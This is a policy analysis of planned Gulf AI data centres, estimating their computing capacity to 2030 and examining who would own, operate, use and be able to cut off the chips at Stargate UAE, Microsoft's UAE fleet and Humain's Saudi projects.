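Stargate UAE would have been by far the largest AI site in the world if it had opened at full size in 2025, but by 2028 it will probably not be among the five largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that the top five American sites will have 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts each by then, and 9.1 gigawatts in total. The Shackelford County site alone would have twice the computing capacity of Stargate UAE, partly because its owners will install newer chips (Epoch AI).

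No single site that Epoch AI tracks is due to have even half of the UAE campus's full 5 gigawatts by 2028. The record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace it would pass 5 gigawatts around the middle of 2028. The projects under construction are behind that trend, so a 5-gigawatt campus finished in 2030 could still be one of the largest in the world. That would no longer be true if the UAE spread the buildings across the country, as officials were considering in September 2026.

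However, the size of one site is a poor guide to national totals. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects that OpenAI's US Stargate sites alone will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, more than the UAE and Saudi projects in Europe 2031's list combined.

### A third centre of computing or a marginal share

Soliman argues that the Gulf could become a "third major global node of compute capacity", after the United States and China. He points to the region's gas, its sovereign wealth funds and its position on the cable routes between Asia, Europe and Africa. He also expects data centres there to serve countries that can't build enough of their own, so his case doesn't depend entirely on the Gulf's share of world capacity. Patel and colleagues predicted in May 2025 that the deals would "noticeably shift the balance of power", while strengthening the American position.

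Although Stargate UAE would hold a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, its projected 2 million H100e in 2028 would exceed everything OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI's computing only grows in line with world sales, it will be using about 12 million H100e by the end of 2027, and all of Stargate UAE would increase that by a sixth.

Third place is also contested. Europe has about 5% of world AI capacity, and Europe 2031 forecasts that this will grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. France alone would have nearly 8 gigawatts, compared with 5 for the Abu Dhabi campus. Many of the European projects, like the Gulf's, have only been announced, so they should be discounted in the same way. Even so, the Gulf would rank third only if its states were counted together and Europe's were counted separately.

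There is not yet much reason to add the Gulf states' figures together, because each state is currently building its own infrastructure. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) that the states would need to treat their investments as a shared regional project. Soliman also presents a joint network as something for the Gulf governments to build after their national sites.

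The Gulf's computing stock would be most significant in comparison with China's, which is small for a country of its size. If Chinese companies kept about 5% of the world total, they would own between 11 and 17 million H100e in 2028. The Gulf would have 14 million, within the same range, if the deals were completed on time, and about half as much as China if only half the volume were delivered.

China could also fall further behind. IDC forecasts that China will have 2,782 exaflops in 2028, equal to only 2.8 million H100s at 16 bits. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But China's total would rise quickly if the United States allowed large exports of Nvidia's H200, which the company was preparing to sell there in April 2026. Whether the Gulf overtakes China depends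 at least as much on US policy towards China as on construction in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

The evidence suggests that the Gulf would hold a small share of world AI computing capacity in 2030, probably 1 to 3%, with a few sites large enough to matter to individual AI companies. The Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* calls the UAE an "emerging AI power", which fits these numbers better than "third node".

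American policy could reduce the share further. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax US companies that build data centres overseas, and that the Commerce Department issued new rules to stop companies getting around chip controls by using foreign data centres. It suggests that the tax might speed up home-grown development in the Gulf. But American companies are supposed to receive four fifths of the UAE's chips. If they stayed away and G42 got no more than its reported share, the on-time total for 2030 would fall from 27 million H100e to less than 12 million, even if Humain kept all its American customers.

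## Who would control the capacity

According to press reports, the May 2025 deal would give G42 one fifth of the UAE's chips and US companies four fifths. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes G42's 100,000 chips a year as going to systems that G42 would own and operate, and the other 400,000 as going to American firms with their own infrastructure in the UAE. But the split doesn't settle who would control the chips, and Stargate UAE, the largest project so far, doesn't follow it. An Emirati company will probably own the chips there, while American companies run and use them.

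Control can mean at least five things:

- Location: whose territory the chips stand on.
- Ownership: who holds title to the chips.
- Operation: who runs the machines from day to day.
- Use: whose work runs on them.
- Cut-off: who could stop the machines, or stop more from arriving.

The projects with enough published detail to count total about 3 million H100e. Gulf-controlled firms would probably own about three quarters of that capacity but operate less than a tenth and use about a twentieth.

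### Stargate UAE and G42's 35,000 chips

G42 is paying for the construction of Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Chavez divides the operating work between the Emirati side, which runs the facility, including its power and cooling, and the American companies, which run the AI systems inside it. The Emirati side already has experience running data centres, since Khazna, in which G42 holds a majority, runs 29 of them in the UAE, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*.

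Epoch AI lists G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. OpenAI didn't mention ownership in its launch announcement. Renting would be normal for OpenAI, which owns very little of the hardware it uses. Emiratis would benefit from the nationwide access to ChatGPT included in the partnership, but as customers of a service that OpenAI runs.

It is less clear who would control the 35,000 chips that G42 was approved to buy in November 2025. G42 told Semafor that it would use them to process data for hyperscalers, developers of AI agents, and customers in energy, health care and geospatial analytics. But Semafor also reported that the chips were for the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, where OpenAI is supposed to be the user. If they are going into Stargate's first two buildings, OpenAI may have to share the space with G42's other customers.

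### Microsoft's fleet

Microsoft's licences for the UAE cover about 26,000 H100e. The company owns and operates these chips, and its president, Brad Smith, said the newest would go into its own data centres, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. But Chavez describes the hardware approved in 2024 as a Microsoft-run enclave inside G42's data centres, so at least some of Microsoft's chips may depend on G42, an Emirati company, for power and cooling.

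Microsoft uses the fleet to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and it and G42 together serve public and private organisations in the UAE. The two companies' 2024 assurance agreement gives Microsoft more contractual protection than any other American company is known to have in the Gulf. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to check compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of in a UAE court. Chavez notes that the agreement seems to cover only systems that Microsoft operates, which would leave out most of what G42 is building.

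### Humain's foreign customers

In Saudi Arabia, the arrangements differ by customer. Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia sets aside 50 megawatts of Rubin chips for an unnamed American client. Chavez expected Humain to own and operate everything in its Nvidia partnership, in which case the client would rent Humain's machines. At the Riyadh site planned with Amazon, Amazon would run the cloud service and Humain would build and run Saudi language models, but the companies haven't disclosed who will own the buildings or the chips. Nebius is expected to bring its own chips to Neom, where DataVolt owns the site.

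| Capacity | H100e | Location | Chip owner | Operator | User | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, complete | 2.0 million | UAE | G42 (likely) | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | UAE, through power and entry; OpenAI and Oracle, through software |
| G42's 35,000 chips, probably part of Stargate | 87,500 | UAE | G42 | G42, or OpenAI and Oracle | Hyperscalers, AI developers, local industry | UAE; the US, for further supply |
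| Microsoft's fleet | 26,000 | UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's and G42's customers | UAE; Microsoft, through software |
| Humain, for a US client | 130,000 | Saudi Arabia | Humain (likely) | Humain (likely) | Unnamed US company | Saudi Arabia; the US, until delivery |
| Humain and Amazon | about 330,000 | Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon | Amazon's customers and Humain | Saudi Arabia; Amazon, through software |
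| Humain and Together AI | 300,000 | Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Together AI's customers | Saudi Arabia; the US, until delivery |
| Nebius at Neom | up to 130,000 | Saudi Arabia | Nebius | Nebius | Nebius's customers | Saudi Arabia; the US, until delivery |
| Humain's own cloud, October 2026 plan | 68,000 | Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Humain's customers | Saudi Arabia; the US, until delivery |

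The Amazon figure is the midpoint of the range for that site, and the Nebius figure assumes Rubin chips. The table leaves out xAI's 500 megawatts because the framework agreement doesn't give a chip count. The rows add up to about 3.0 million H100e if G42's 35,000 chips are counted as part of Stargate.

| Test | Gulf-controlled, best estimate | Possible range | Share of the 3.0 million |
|---|---|---|---|
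| Location | 3.0 million H100e | 3.0 million | 100% |
| Ownership | 2.2 million | 0.16–2.8 million | 74% |
| Operation | 0.2–0.3 million | 0.07–0.6 million | 7–10% |
| Use | under 0.16 million | 0–0.5 million | about 5% or less |
| Cut-off | 3.0 million, shared with the US | 3.0 million | 100% |

The range for ownership is wide because the ownership of Stargate's chips, about 1.9 million H100e, is unconfirmed. The estimate for use by Gulf organisations is low because G42 and Humain mainly want to sell computing to others. It would reach 0.5 million H100e only if Gulf organisations used all of Microsoft's fleet and the whole Amazon site as well as the two companies' own chips.

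These shares cover only the announced projects, not the whole deal. American companies have announced few projects that would use their 400,000 chips a year. If those companies imported all of their chips, Gulf firms' share of ownership would fall sharply.

### Whose chips would fill Stargate

Stargate UAE's gigawatt needs about 500,000 Blackwell chips, which is five years of G42's reported share. The first 200 megawatts would take about 100,000, or one year's share. The match looks like a coincidence, because the 100,000 figure comes from the buildings' power capacity, not from export quotas. Nellis, reporting on the launch in May 2025, cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a 72-chip GB300 server draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would run about 1,400 servers.

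Epoch AI does not specify which company would import the chips, writing that "G42 and/or Oracle" can reportedly acquire 100,000 a year. G42's share alone would be too small for Epoch AI's schedule, which projects 2 million H100e at Stargate in January 2028. That implies about 300,000 chips, but G42's share for 2026 and 2027 totals only 200,000. Even if G42 put all of them into Stargate and left none for its own cloud business, it would need another 100,000, perhaps carried over from its unused 2025 share. If it used only Blackwell chips, G42 would not fill the cluster until 2030. Oracle, which has its own export permit, would probably have to import some of the chips, unless the July 2026 exemption has made the shares irrelevant.

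The next table shows how much depends on the answer. It assumes that the UAE imports its full allowance of Blackwell chips for five years (2.5 million chips, or 6.25 million H100e) and that OpenAI uses all of Stargate.

| Source of Stargate's chips | Who owns them | Owned by G42 | Used by US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's share | G42 | 1.25 million H100e (20%) | 6.25 million (100%) |
| US companies' share | Oracle | 1.25 million (20%) | at least 5 million (80%) |
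| US companies' share | G42 | 2.5 million (40%) | at least 5 million (80%) |
| Both shares, with G42 as landlord of every site | G42 | 6.25 million (100%) | at least 5 million (80%) |

In the last row, G42 would own the entire cluster and US companies would have exclusive rights to rent their part. Just Security raised concerns about this arrangement in 2025. All four rows are compatible with the reported split.

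G42 could also split its chips between Stargate and its own cloud. The chips in its first approval would make up 35% of those in Stargate's first 200 megawatts. If G42 supplied the same share of every part of Stargate, it would use 175,000 of its 500,000 chips there and keep 325,000 for its own cloud. US companies would then use at least 87% of the total. Patel and colleagues expected hyperscalers to rent chips from G42's cloud as well, which would raise the American share further.

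### The argument from physical custody

Contracts and software permissions matter only while the host state respects them. Chavez warns that, without a clear legal structure, a host country's sovereignty over physical assets may override American influence, whatever the parties intended. Sam Winter-Levy, an analyst quoted by Arab News, said that in a dispute Gulf governments could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips.

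A seizure would not be technically difficult. State-owned companies supply the electricity, and Khazna's staff already run the buildings. The government could bar American employees, and local engineers could wipe the servers and load models that anyone can download. The government could then pool chips that several tenants had been using separately into one very large cluster. Dispersing the campus, as officials were considering in 2026, would make pooling less useful for training but wouldn't prevent a seizure.

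Custody also makes it easier to steal the models themselves. Patel and colleagues point out that an advanced model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, take up only a few terabytes. Copying 2 terabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. They recommend limiting the speed of any channel that could carry weights out of the building. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, long enough for someone to notice. They also want unannounced inspections, because a person with physical access to a chip can falsify the location it reports.

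Control could also shift without a confrontation. Chavez gives the example of an operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips and then adds a few thousand more, some extra power and another building. Each step complies with the rules, but no American official ever reviews the resulting site as a whole. The companies might also make concessions to keep Gulf funding and customers.

### What Washington and the companies could do

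The strongest source of American leverage is the supply of new chips. If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a seized fleet's share of it would, without new chips, fall to 38% of its original level after one year and 15% after two. No other country could replace the American supply. According to Just Security, China couldn't export anywhere near as many chips in 2025 as the United States had promised the Gulf.

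Withholding spare parts would reduce capacity more slowly. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, a 100,000-chip site would still have about 86,000 working after three years. Withdrawing software and staff would be faster. OpenAI could stop supplying its models, and Microsoft could shut down its cloud service, though the hardware would still run other programs. American engineers could leave, but most of the local workforce would stay. Microsoft has almost 1,000 staff in the UAE, fewer than 100 of them engineers.

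A seizure would also put Gulf investments abroad at risk. The UAE has promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and Washington could freeze those investments in response. Gulf governments would also risk losing American tenants, who can build elsewhere. The UAE connects data centres only slightly faster than the United States, which would not be enough to keep tenants who no longer trusted their landlord. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took around 22 months in the UAE before the 2026 war and about two years in the United States.

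But American leverage has limits. Chavez notes that officials usually revoke licences only after something has gone wrong, and that revoking them is expensive for American companies too. The UAE also has influence in Washington. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) points to the UAE's investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and to Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, which both own stakes in G42 and want it to keep its access to chips.

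On balance, custody of the chips would matter most in the first months of a crisis, but control over the supply of new ones would matter more after a year or two. A Gulf government would gain from seizing the chips only if it valued having a few million H100e right away more than all the American chips it could expect later. That looks unlikely while relations are good. It would become more likely if the United States had already cut off supply, because the Gulf government would then have less to lose.

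### If G42 became an American company

G42's licence exemption ends in April 2027 unless it becomes a US company, a condition that could change the ownership count more than any construction project. If G42 became a US company, the chips would stay where they are, but the capacity owned by Gulf-controlled companies in the projects above would fall from 2.2 million H100e to about 0.2 million, nearly all of it Humain's.

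Nobody outside the administration seems to know what the clause requires. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language. G42 might only have to incorporate in a US state, which would change little about who runs it. Selling a majority stake would transfer ownership, and Bloomberg reported that G42 has held exploratory talks about such a sale. G42 could instead put its most sensitive business under a separate, American-controlled board, which would mainly affect how that business is run. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with all requirements.

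G42 sells "sovereign AI", the promise that governments can rent its computing power and keep legal and political control of their data. But US law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch. G42 can avoid the choice if the Commerce Department renews its approval, and EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may be using the deadline mainly as leverage.

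### Published terms and secret ones

Official documents contain only a few sentences on who may operate and use the machines. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the Abu Dhabi campus's computing resources were "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and that the two governments would tighten checks on customers' identities. The department didn't specify in the announcement who approves providers. G42's cloud business could qualify, so the wording doesn't guarantee that the users would be American.

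The July 2026 rule is more exact about recipients. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) note in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that every end user must be on the approved list, even when chips are transferred, so G42 can't simply pass its chips to an unlisted Emirati company. The list in the Federal Register names G42, its cloud unit and Core42, but not Khazna. It extends approval to subsidiaries only for the American companies. Khazna can still provide the buildings, but it would probably need a licence to receive chips in its own name.

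Control over remote use is the least clear. The rule has no separate provision for customers who rent chips over a network, although general restrictions on end uses and end users still apply. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced another rule to block Chinese companies' access to AI chips overseas, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Enforcing it will depend on identity checks, which can fail. For example, Patel and colleagues say the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC ended up making most of the processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips through Sophgo, which they call a shell company.

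Most of the other terms remain secret. In October 2025 Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, and to require activity logs, audits and American inspections, but the conditions are still unpublished. Microsoft and G42 have described their assurance agreement but not released its text, and Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement when Chavez wrote. In 2025 Just Security listed other terms that the published documents still don't specify, including the penalties for violations and Washington's rights to oversee how the chips are used. Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", where data stored in the Gulf would fall under US jurisdiction, but neither government has announced one.

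### Gulf-owned capacity abroad

Counting by territory misses the machines that Gulf companies run in other countries. In May 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that Core42 had a 10-megawatt data centre in Fort Worth, Texas, and a 70-megawatt campus in upstate New York. If the 80 megawatts is IT power, it could power about 53,000 H100e using H100s, or 100,000 using Blackwell chips. The Blackwell figure is more than G42's publicly known licence for the UAE. They wrote that the New York campus could pass 200 megawatts in 2026. That would make it about as large as Stargate's first two buildings. G42 is also planning data centres in France and Italy, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*.

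The UAE's pledge to match its data centres with others in the United States could greatly increase the capacity the Gulf owns. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* calls G42 the preferred contractor for the country's foreign data-centre investments. If Emirati investors financed and owned an American equivalent of Stargate UAE, the Gulf would own roughly 2 million more H100e without any increase in the capacity located there.

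The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* warns that state-backed Emirati companies can now buy millions of chips and build huge data centres at home and abroad. The July rule is narrower, since it covers shipments to the UAE and the only state-backed companies it exempts from licensing are G42, its cloud unit and Core42. The chips Core42 installs in Texas or New York never leave the United States, so they don't count towards the UAE's allowance, and American authorities could seize them without Abu Dhabi's help.
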